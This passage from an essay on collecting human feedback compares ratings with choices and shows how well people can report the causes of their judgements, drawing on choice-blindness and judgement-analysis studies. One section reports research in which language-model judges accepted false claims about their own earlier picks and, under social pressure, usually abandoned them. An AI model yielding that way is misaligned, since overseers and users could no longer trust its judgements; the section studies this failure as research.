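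Raters usually score messages one at a time but always choose between messages they see together, so a developer who switches from ratings to choices changes both the response format and what raters can compare. Seeing both messages isn't necessarily better, because a bereaved family will receive only one, and a flaw that nobody notices without a comparison may not matter to them. But an experienced reader may need the comparison to notice something that would hurt the family, even if the family couldn't say why.

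### How often the formats disagree

Bansal and colleagues tried to separate these two changes by asking people to score responses on the same 1–7 scale, either singly or side by side. The single and side-by-side scores gave inconsistent orderings for 58% of the 500 pairs compared. Since both formats used scores, the difference between rating and choosing can't explain the inconsistency.

Their comparison of single ratings with actual choices gave almost the same result. Ratings and choices matched on 40.6% of 500 pairs. In most of the mismatches, people preferred one response in one format and treated the two as equal in the other. Preferences reversed in only 14.2% of all pairs, but that was about a third of the pairs where both formats gave a definite preference.

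Different people did the rating and the choosing, with 13 in each group, so these figures don't mean that people changed their minds 58% of the time. People also disagreed a good deal within the same format. When a fourth person made the same choices, they agreed with the majority of the first three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. If the ratings and choices had been unrelated but equally likely to favour each response or call a tie, they would still have matched on about 33% of pairs, not much below the observed 40.6%. The study therefore shows how poorly one group's ratings predict another group's choices, but not how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

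A few written explanations suggest that the format contributed to the disagreement. In one case, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored each one separately marked the denser response down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The disagreement also affects how developers test their models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. People compared the selected responses with those of a reference model. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the rating-trained model improved it slightly more, by 5.0 points against 4.3. A reward model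 can therefore do better on held-out judgements partly because they are in the same format as its training data.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

The painting study by Zhao and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because the same people used both formats on the same works. It covered 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. Five experts for each type judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

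The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings of the same type, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 paintings. Altogether they gave 3,750 scores, which took roughly 7 hours, and made 45,900 comparisons, which took about 108.

The researchers used chess's Elo system to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking. A painting gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one, and an unexpected result changes the scores more than an expected one. They measured how closely the experts' rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, which corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for choices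 and 0.62 for ratings.

Choices gave higher agreement than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The gap tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities. In a separate breakdown, it was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare two works than to score a quality that is hard to define.

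Part of the advantage of comparisons may come from having more data. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert for each quality but got only one score, so random errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. The researchers also used each expert's scores to work out which painting they favoured in the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the actual choices but on only 28.7% of the choices implied by their scores. Averaging can't explain that gap, though the coarse rating scale may explain some of it, since two paintings with the same score count as a tie even if the expert prefers one. The experts had also seen all the paintings before they started comparing them, and the study can't rule out an effect of familiarity.

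### What higher agreement can and can't show

High agreement among experts doesn't necessarily mean that the choices captured their tacit standards better, because experts can have different standards. If one values boldness and another values delicacy, a format that recorded both accurately would show them disagreeing.

The prominence effect could raise agreement while hiding a real difference. Suppose one reader gives restraint a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6. If having to choose raises both weights to 0.9, they will agree more often, but their choices will describe both of them less accurately. The larger gap for subjective qualities fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that comparison removes noise, so the study can't show which is correct.

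Some of its evidence suggests that choices captured more than shared habits. The experts had discussed the paintings and agreed on which were of high, medium and low quality. Rankings based on choices put a painting from each group in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings based on ratings. But this standard was again a shared one. Individual experts were also fairly consistent, giving the same answer to between 78% and 93% of repeated pairs, but that doesn't show whether either format captured an individual's standard. To find out, researchers could use one expert's scores and choices to predict which new paintings that expert would select for an exhibition, then ask the expert whether the weights behind the prediction seemed right.

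### Putting a price on the difference

Choices may be better for putting items in order, but they leave out how much each difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to pick the best model. For example, two language models might differ on two prompts, each giving the better answer to one. Two developers might agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices would be identical, so any method that uses only those choices must recommend the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

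Inferring intensity from how often people choose each option, as the Bradley-Terry model does, doesn't solve this. Freedman and colleagues gave the same warning about their kidney scores. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a spelling mistake could look as important as removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would choose both improvements. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

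Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They reported that it took about 6 to 10% longer per item than choosing alone. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's spread, to correct for personal scales, and trained the model to reproduce the differences. For our reader, replacing A with B is worth 1.8 points and replacing B with C is worth 0.6, so a single pair of answers should show that they would pay three times as much for the first replacement.

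The most direct test used two simple models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave choices and amounts for each prompt, then said which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information, because judging a whole model is different from making the judgements used in training.

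The results for ordinary chatbot training were more mixed. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. The gap widened when the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, with rates of 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum consider this a sensible trade because style matters less than substance. It could be a loss for tacit values, because much of what makes a condolence letter good is its tone, and a labeller may not think to put a high price on it.

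The labellers also never paid anything, and money may change the answer as well as measure its strength, as it did for the casino players. In Fischer and Hawkins's experiments, stating a value in money reduced the influence of the most important attribute, while saying how strongly one preferred an option did not reduce it in the same way. A developer who wants to measure the strength of a preference without changing how much each attribute counts might therefore try asking "how much better?" first.

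### Combining ratings and choices

Collecting both formats lets a developer use choices to order the items and ratings to set their level. Zhao and colleagues did this by choosing as anchors a few paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed most closely, typically two each at scores of about 2, 3 and 4. They set a target for each anchor on the Elo scale, with 400 points between one score and the next. They then ran through all the comparisons 150 times, updating every painting's points and, after each run, moving the anchors 15% of the way back towards their targets. They used an S-shaped curve to convert the final points into scores between 1 and 5.

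As a check, the researchers repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the anchors, so the result doesn't depend much on which model they used. But both versions started from the same choices and anchors, so any bias in those would affect both.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and choices in one statistical model, so that both provide information about the same hidden values. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality and estimates that item's value, the threshold, from the data. In a simple version with only thumbs up and thumbs down, a reader whose threshold is 5 would approve of A about 27% of the time, B 69% and C 80%.

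In simulations with 100 items, combining ratings with comparisons helped when the best items mattered most, each comparison used more of the budget than a rating, and early ratings guided which items to compare. In one such simulation, the match with the true values, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The exact mix made little difference as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. Combining the formats didn't help when every item mattered equally.

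Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, apply the same idea to picking the best few items from a large pool. Their method chooses each question by how much the answer should reduce serious mistakes about which items belong in the final group. It tends to use thumbs-up ratings early to find promising candidates and comparisons later to separate them. A developer could use it to pick ten model letters out of several hundred drafts. Goldberger and Rudi warn against rewarding a method only for reducing uncertainty. Ratings, unlike comparisons, can show how good the items are on average, but that doesn't help anyone choose between them. In simulations, their method beat the few existing alternatives.

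The simulated evaluators in both studies had one hidden value for each item, which determined both their ratings and their choices. Research on preference reversals suggests that real people may not have a single value behind both. A developer can check by asking the same readers to rate and compare the same messages. If most of the messages that score well alone but lose in comparisons are warm, the readers are probably weighting warmth differently in the two tasks. Combining the ratings and choices would then give warmth a compromise weight that the readers used in neither task.

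## How well people can report the causes of their judgements

Ratings and choices record what the reader preferred, but the developer has to work out why. Asking the reader would be simpler, and most people answer questions like "why did you pick B?" readily and sincerely, but their answers can still be wrong. Psychologists have checked such answers by setting up judgements whose causes they could measure and then asking people for their reasons.

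### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes the best-known of these experiments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

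In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised the frequency of the target answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

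People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements rather than observe them. People work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, using theories they mostly share with those around them, and this can feel just like looking inward. For example, a fine weave seems a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place on the table. Polanyi had said that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

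### Comparing people with strangers

If people get their reasons from shared theories, a stranger should be able to guess those reasons. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at the interview and had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence them.

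Nisbett and Wilson give the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to count, and the strangers were just as accurate. But the experiment is weaker than these figures suggest, because each correlation covers only five facts and a low one could easily arise by chance. The figures also compare group averages, which can hide what individual women knew about their own judgement.

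A developer can use the same comparison. Suppose our reader says that warmth makes a condolence message good. If people who have never seen the messages say the same, the reader's answer may only reflect common opinion. It would be better evidence of self-knowledge if strangers wouldn't have guessed it and it also predicted the reader's choices.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their judgements accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. They expected people to overlook things that did not happen, because an absence is harder to notice than an event. Restraint is easy to overlook for this reason, since it consists largely of what a writer leaves out. Message B is good partly because it does not tell the family how they feel, but the affectionate phrases in message A are easier to quote. A reader influenced by B's restraint could therefore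 easily talk about warmth instead.

### Were the tests fair?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also granted that people who named another influence might have been right, because it could have mattered more to them than the one being tested. And they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

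*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that the stockings experiment has a more basic problem, which Smith and Miller raised in 1978. Suppose that shoppers look at the stockings from left to right, compare each pair with the one before, and prefer the newer pair unless it seems worse. Because the stockings are identical, they will choose the last pair. They would be right to say that they chose by quality and not by position. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views four flats on four days and takes the one they saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

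This explanation is untested, because nobody asked the shoppers whether they compared the stockings this way. If everyone had followed the rule exactly and seen no differences, everyone would have chosen the last pair. Even if the explanation is correct, the shoppers' reports could mislead a developer. A shopper who praised the weave of the last pair may have reported their thoughts accurately, but a model trained to look for that weave would not have learned why the shopper chose that pair.

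Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of what people know about their own decisions. Outside pressures such as the wish to please should not affect the answers. Questions should be about what drove the decision, be asked during it or immediately afterwards, and give people the same cues they had when deciding. Many studies of unconscious influence fail at least one of these conditions. In a reply, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated how much evidence there was.

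Researchers also disagree about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people know the contents of their minds, such as what they are thinking, feeling and paying attention to, but not the processes that produced them. For example, people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they remembered it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stockings experiment, argues that sceptics test whether people know what caused a mental process, when introspection is about the process itself. On this view, a shopper could know how they decided without knowing why the last pair looked better.

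### Wilson's retreat

In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson (2002) gave up part of the original claim. He accepted the critics' point that contents and processes are hard to separate. If a song reminds someone of a teacher, and the teacher reminds them of a wrestler, they are aware of each thought, but the whole chain looks like a process. Wilson replaced the distinction with one between the conscious self and an "adaptive unconscious" that produces many judgements and feelings. People have to guess at the causes of responses that the unconscious produces. But they have privileged access to the cause when it is conscious thought, and Wilson conceded that the original argument "was wrong" about these cases.

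Wilson still defended the comparison with strangers. He, Patricia Laser and Julie Stone had asked students to record their mood every day for five weeks, along with possible influences such as sleep and how they were getting on with friends. The students then estimated how closely each influence had tracked their mood. Their estimates were only modestly accurate, and other students who knew nothing about them did equally well by guessing about a typical student. Both groups were right that friendships mattered but wrong to think that sleep did. The students who kept records agreed with one another much less than the strangers did, which suggests that they used private knowledge, but this didn't make them more accurate overall. Wilson found that people had no net advantage in judging themselves across several such studies, whereas Newell and Shanks cite three in which people explained themselves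 better than observers could.

Later evidence is more favourable to introspection. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025) compared how people said they had chosen with the process that best fitted their choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but people were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

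People can report some causes of their judgements but have to infer others. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe introspection as building a story from whatever is conscious, which may or may not match the rest of the mind. This is a particular problem for tacit values. A reader who consciously checked each message against a list could probably report the list, but that standard would already be in words. A reader who feels that message B "just reads better" can report much less and has to infer more.

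### Defending a choice one did not make

Critics of the stockings experiment can always dispute what caused the participants' choices. Choice blindness studies largely avoid this dispute because researchers ask people to explain choices they never made.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked for the reason, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). When they missed one, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might explain that he preferred blondes. In interviews afterwards, 84% of people said they would have noticed such a swap.

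Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a survey form, and a trick in the form reversed the meaning of some statements. When they discussed their answers, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. In other cases they defended the opposite of what they had marked, even on contested issues. The detection rate was higher than in the earlier study, which fits the idea that people are more likely to notice a change to a firmer opinion, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

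The false feedback can also have lasting effects. Wu cites later experiments in which people who were misled about which face they preferred carried that false preference into new choices. In others, experimenters reversed people's answers to political questions, and this shifted how they intended to vote.

### Swapped responses in an annotation task

In March 2026, Wu applied the method to the kind of feedback that trains chatbots. Fifty people, recruited online, each saw 20 pairs of responses from a public collection of human feedback, displayed side by side, and picked the better response in each pair. On half the trials, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten trials, the page showed the response they had rejected.

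This made 200 swapped trials, and people objected on only 18 of them, or 9%. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. Their explanations for swapped responses were about as long as their explanations for real choices and took about as long to write. But when Wu compared each explanation with the two responses, the ones that contained no objection turned out to be of three types:

| Explanation on a swapped trial | Number | Share |
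|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Too general to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One person compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and they praised it for "specific and accurate information". This is confabulation like that in the face experiments. We learn much less from a general explanation such as "Good response. I like it", because the person could have written it about almost anything.

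The 91% figure for unnoticed swaps therefore covers very different kinds of behaviour. Only 21% of the explanations clearly took their content from the wrong response. These counts are approximate because language models sorted the explanations. Their judgements of whether someone had objected agreed perfectly, but judging where a reason came from was harder, and a second review moved 13 explanations to another category.

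### What an unnoticed swap can show

Someone who doesn't object to a swap may not have had a strong preference between the two responses. Participants agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, and someone who found two responses about equally good could sincerely defend either. Researchers could test this by asking how strong each preference was before swapping anything. If people missed swaps even when they had just called one response much better, weak preference could not explain those misses.

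Poor memory is another possible explanation. The responses were unfamiliar, could be up to 500 characters long and often made similar points. After choosing, people could no longer see them side by side. They may have known their own values and exactly why they preferred one response, but failed to recognise it later because they didn't remember the text.

Some people may also have believed the page, which stated as fact that they had selected the response, and assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. They had some reason not to object, because the site paid them for the work and the study admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had never objected described the swapping. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, they make up 40% of the participants,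 though some of the nine may have worked it out only when asked.

Wu argues that it makes no difference to developers whether people noticed the swap without saying so, because developers would collect the same wrong label either way. But the swap happened after the person had chosen. Ordinary annotation records the choice when the person clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The result matters more for written explanations, because it shows that people can write a reason to fit whichever choice they are shown. An explanation therefore doesn't prove that the person had that reason when they chose.

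The 69 explanations that matched the original choice are the most interesting for tacit values. One person wrote that a response "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the response they had chosen but not the one on the screen. They had evidently retained something from the original judgement, either a memory of the text or a reason formed while choosing. Suppose our reader picks B, sees A under the heading "your choice", and writes that it gives the family space. The reader can't have taken that from A, so it is better evidence about the choice than a remark that fits the displayed text.

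The surviving reason still may not have caused the choice. The reader might have preferred B for its rhythm, quickly thought of a respectable reason and remembered that instead. Some matches may also be coincidences, since two responses to the same question share a lot of content. Wu sorted only the explanations from swapped trials, so there is no count of how often an explanation of a real choice happens to fit the rejected response. A stronger test would check whether reasons that survived a swap predict the same person's later choices better than reasons that followed the swapped text.

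### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, so Wu tried a similar trick on 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model picked a response and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had picked the other response. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation.

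When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Six models caught nearly all the false statements with or without reasons. Social pressure worked much better than false information. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better, the typical model gave way 91.4% of the time.

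It may be best to ask human annotators for their reasons as they choose, while both responses are still on the screen. The reasons might still be inaccurate, but this would stop annotators from explaining the wrong text.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels would cause. The condolence messages show what to expect. Suppose that the developer's records reverse 20% of the reader's choices at random. The reader prefers B to A 85.8% of the time, so the records will show B winning 0.8 × 85.8% + 0.2 × 14.2%, or 71.5% of the time. Converting the recorded rates back into differences in value gives:

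| Choice | True difference | Difference after 20% of labels are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| C over A | 2.4 | 1.10 |
| C over B | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The order of the messages doesn't change, so a test that only checks which message ranks higher would not detect a problem. But the differences are roughly half as large, and the larger ones have shrunk more. If the developer again used the last two pairs to work out the weights, restraint would seem to matter about three times as much as warmth instead of four times.

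Wu found much the same with real data. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses, reversed up to half of the labels at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs. That gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, hardly changed. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 2.5 points with 20%.

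To test whether this mattered in use, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank steadily as more labels were wrong, and disappeared when half were wrong. It had to disappear at that point, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. The useful finding is the steady loss at lower error rates, which a developer who watched only accuracy could miss. Every faulty reward model also gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, as expected, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. Wu didn't train a language model on the faulty scores.

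People probably make more mistakes on close calls, so Wu also reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. But reversing every close call adds more errors than an unsure annotator would make. Someone with no real preference would get about half of them the "wrong" way round, and the reward model would correctly learn that the responses are about equally good.

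### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, described people who ran out of reasons for their moral judgements. The researchers told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many eventually admitted that they couldn't explain their judgement, but they didn't change it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. It became a standard example for his theory that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards.

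Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students did have reasons, but the interviewers wouldn't accept them. Readers don't have to believe a story's claim that nobody was harmed, and they may reasonably think the pair took a serious risk. Others think incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone, which is a moral principle even if they can't derive it from another one. When Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who agreed with either kind of reason, hardly any dumbfounded people were left.

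Cillian McHugh and colleagues later reproduced dumbfounding in interviews and computer tasks (2017). *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) challenged the way Royzman and colleagues had excluded people. Anyone can agree with a reason a researcher offers, so agreement doesn't show that the person's judgement was based on it. McHugh and colleagues excluded people only if they had also mentioned the reason themselves, and in some of their studies only if they applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met these stricter criteria for exclusion, and dumbfounding reappeared.

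The dispute is partly about what should count as a reason. Suppose our reader says that nobody should tell a widow how she feels, but can't say what harm it would do. Haidt's interviewer might record this as a judgement without a reason, while Royzman and colleagues would record a principle. McHugh and colleagues would want to know whether the reader stated the principle unprompted and also objected to the same thing in a letter to a bereaved parent. The comparison with the second letter is the most useful check for a developer, because it tests the reader's stated principle against their judgements.

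Annotation forms can fail to identify people who judge consistently but can't say why. Wu's form checked that explanations were long and varied enough, so people who couldn't explain a preference had to write something anyway. Some of the 71 general answers may have come from them. A form that accepted "I can't say" would let them skip the explanation.

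## Stated priorities compared with priorities inferred from judgements

Psychologists have compared people's stated principles with their judgements since the 1960s, usually with numbers. They ask someone how much each feature of a case matters, which gives stated weights, and they estimate inferred weights from how much each feature affects the person's judgements. If the weights differ, the person may be wrong about their own priorities, or the statistics may be misleading.

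Researchers call the statistical part judgement analysis or policy capturing. Joe Ward recalled in a Brunswik Society newsletter (2022) that both names came out of informal conversations he took part in at a US Air Force personnel laboratory.

### How judgement analysis works

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, used the method to study how British family doctors prescribe drugs. Harries described imaginary patients by 12 or 13 features, such as whether they smoked and what job they did. Each doctor said how likely they would be to prescribe a drug for each patient, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A regression then found the weights that came closest to reproducing that doctor's answers:

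predicted rating = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Age and blood pressure have different units, so researchers usually standardise the weights. A standardised weight is how much the rating changes when a feature changes by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in that set of cases. Finally, the researcher asks the person to rate each feature's importance, or to divide 100 points among the features.

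Researchers often ask a person to rate some cases twice. The two sets of ratings typically correlate at about 0.7, so no formula could predict them perfectly. Even a formula that predicts well may not describe how the person thinks. In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they have the same overall shape as the judgements but may work differently.

If the reader of condolence messages can report the hidden values exactly, the developer can read the differences between messages straight from the ratings instead of estimating them from repeated choices. C's rating is 2.4 points above A's and 0.6 above B's, which again gives weights of 0.8 for restraint and 0.2 for warmth. The developer then asks the reader to divide 100 points between the two qualities, and the reader gives 80 to warmth and 20 to restraint:

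| Message | Reader's rating | Value implied by stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| C | 6.4 | 7.6 |

The stated weights put A well above B, but the reader chooses B over A 86% of the time.

### How many features people use

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and found that people overestimate the importance of minor features and underestimate the few that matter most. Formulas with only a few features predicted judgements well. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was usually above 0.8 in artificial tasks and in the 0.70s in realistic ones.

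In a 1970 experiment, 131 students judged the prospects of developing countries from four features. Of these students, 98% said they had used all four, but regressions of their judgements showed that only 26% had. Harries describes similar results from longer lists, where people used six to nine of 64 features and one to six of 19. The doctors in Harries's own study used about four. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports a related error, that people judge other people, foods and products after far less information than expected.

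These counts probably leave out some features that have a small influence, because researchers count a feature as used only if its weight is clearly different from zero. Suppose our reader rounds to whole numbers and gives A, B and C scores of 4, 6 and 6. C is then two points above A and level with B, which gives restraint a weight of 0.67 and warmth a weight of zero, even though the reader cares about warmth. More messages would reduce the effect of rounding, but a small weight would still be harder to detect than a large one.

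People may also report what they looked at instead of what influenced them. Harries had 30 doctors choose which facts about a patient to reveal before deciding. Their stated weights were closer to the pattern of what they looked at than to what affected their decisions. Similarly, a reader who checks every condolence message for the right name might call the name very important, even if it is always right and so never affects a rating.

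### Which weights predict better

John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, thought Slovic and Lichtenstein's view of stated weights was "no longer justifiable". They argued that researchers should compare the judgements each set of weights predicts, since quite different weights can predict similar judgements.

The figures below, from their review and from Harries, show how much of the variation in people's judgements each set of weights accounted for on average. The last column gives the result with all features weighted equally.

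| What people judged | Features | Stated weights | Inferred weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for financial aid | 3 | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Applications to graduate school | 7 | 53% | 66% | 39% |
| Patients with depression | 8 | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| Patients with arthritis | 10 | 39% | 73% | 41% |

Inferred weights have an unfair advantage in such comparisons because the regression is fitted to the same judgements the weights are then used to predict. The researchers corrected for this in the two studies of applications. A better test uses judgements held out from the regression, but John and Edwards complained that few researchers had done this. Stated weights still predicted less well than inferred ones in later experiments that used held-out judgements, including those in Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992).

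Stated weights usually predict people's judgements better than equal weights do, so people know something about their priorities. But in the arthritis study, equal weights predicted better for 49 of the 89 doctors. For those 49, a researcher would have predicted better by knowing only which features to include than by also asking how much each one mattered.

Our reader is an extreme case. If warmth and restraint were unrelated and varied equally across a large batch of messages, values calculated from the reader's stated weights would correlate with the hidden values at only 0.47, compared with 0.86 for equal weights.

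The result also depends on which messages are in the batch. If warm messages also tended to be restrained (a correlation of 0.5), the reader's stated weights would do much better, at 0.79. If warm messages tended to be unrestrained (a correlation of −0.5), the figure would fall to about zero. John and Edwards make the general point that almost any weights work when good qualities go together, but weights matter when people have to give up one quality for another. A developer who wants to test stated weights therefore needs plenty of pairs like A and B.

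### How the method can underestimate self-knowledge

A regression can't easily separate the effects of correlated features. Harries describes a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau in which judges seemed to use at most three features when the features were correlated. When the researchers varied the features independently, the same judges used nine to eleven. A judge who said they used ten features would therefore have seemed wrong until the features were varied independently.

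The choice of statistic also affects how accurate people's stated priorities appear. Some researchers measure a feature's importance by the share of variation it explains, which depends on the square of its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and equally varied, unrelated features, restraint would explain 94% of the variation and warmth 6%. A reader who correctly divided 100 points 80 to 20 would then seem to underestimate the more important feature and overestimate the less important one, which is the pattern Slovic and Lichtenstein found.

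Standardised weights have a different problem, because they depend on how much each feature varies. If one point of restraint affects a reader's judgements four times as much as one point of warmth, but warmth typically varies by three points in a batch and restraint by only one, the standardised weights for warmth and restraint would be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. A reader who correctly said that restraint matters four times as much per point would then appear to be exaggerating.

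People may also follow rules that a weighted sum can't express. Our reader might like warmth in a restrained message and find it cloying in an intrusive one. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, found many such combined effects when two stockbrokers rated stocks on 11 factors. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* also found that people's descriptions of such rules explained some judgements that the linear regression missed. But in most studies, adding combined effects helps little. Harries tested whether combined effects could explain the doctors' apparent lack of self-knowledge and concluded that they could not.

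Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that the priorities a person states and those a statistician infers from the person's judgements are both imperfect attempts to recover the same rule, so either could be wrong when they differ. Rakow and colleagues once replaced the human judge with a formula that used seven features to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When they analysed its predictions by the usual regression, the inferred weights differed from the formula's actual weights, a mismatch that would have suggested poor self-insight in a person.

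More recent work tries to avoid some of these problems. Morris and colleagues asked people whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, and fitted models that allowed for those shortcuts. They found that people often describe their choices accurately. Dividing 100 points may also be a poor way for people to express what they know. In a 1983 study that Harries mentions, people explained their priorities to others well enough for the others to reproduce their judgements. However, some people state their weights accurately on the usual forms, so the forms can't be the only reason that others don't.

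### Learning a rule with known weights

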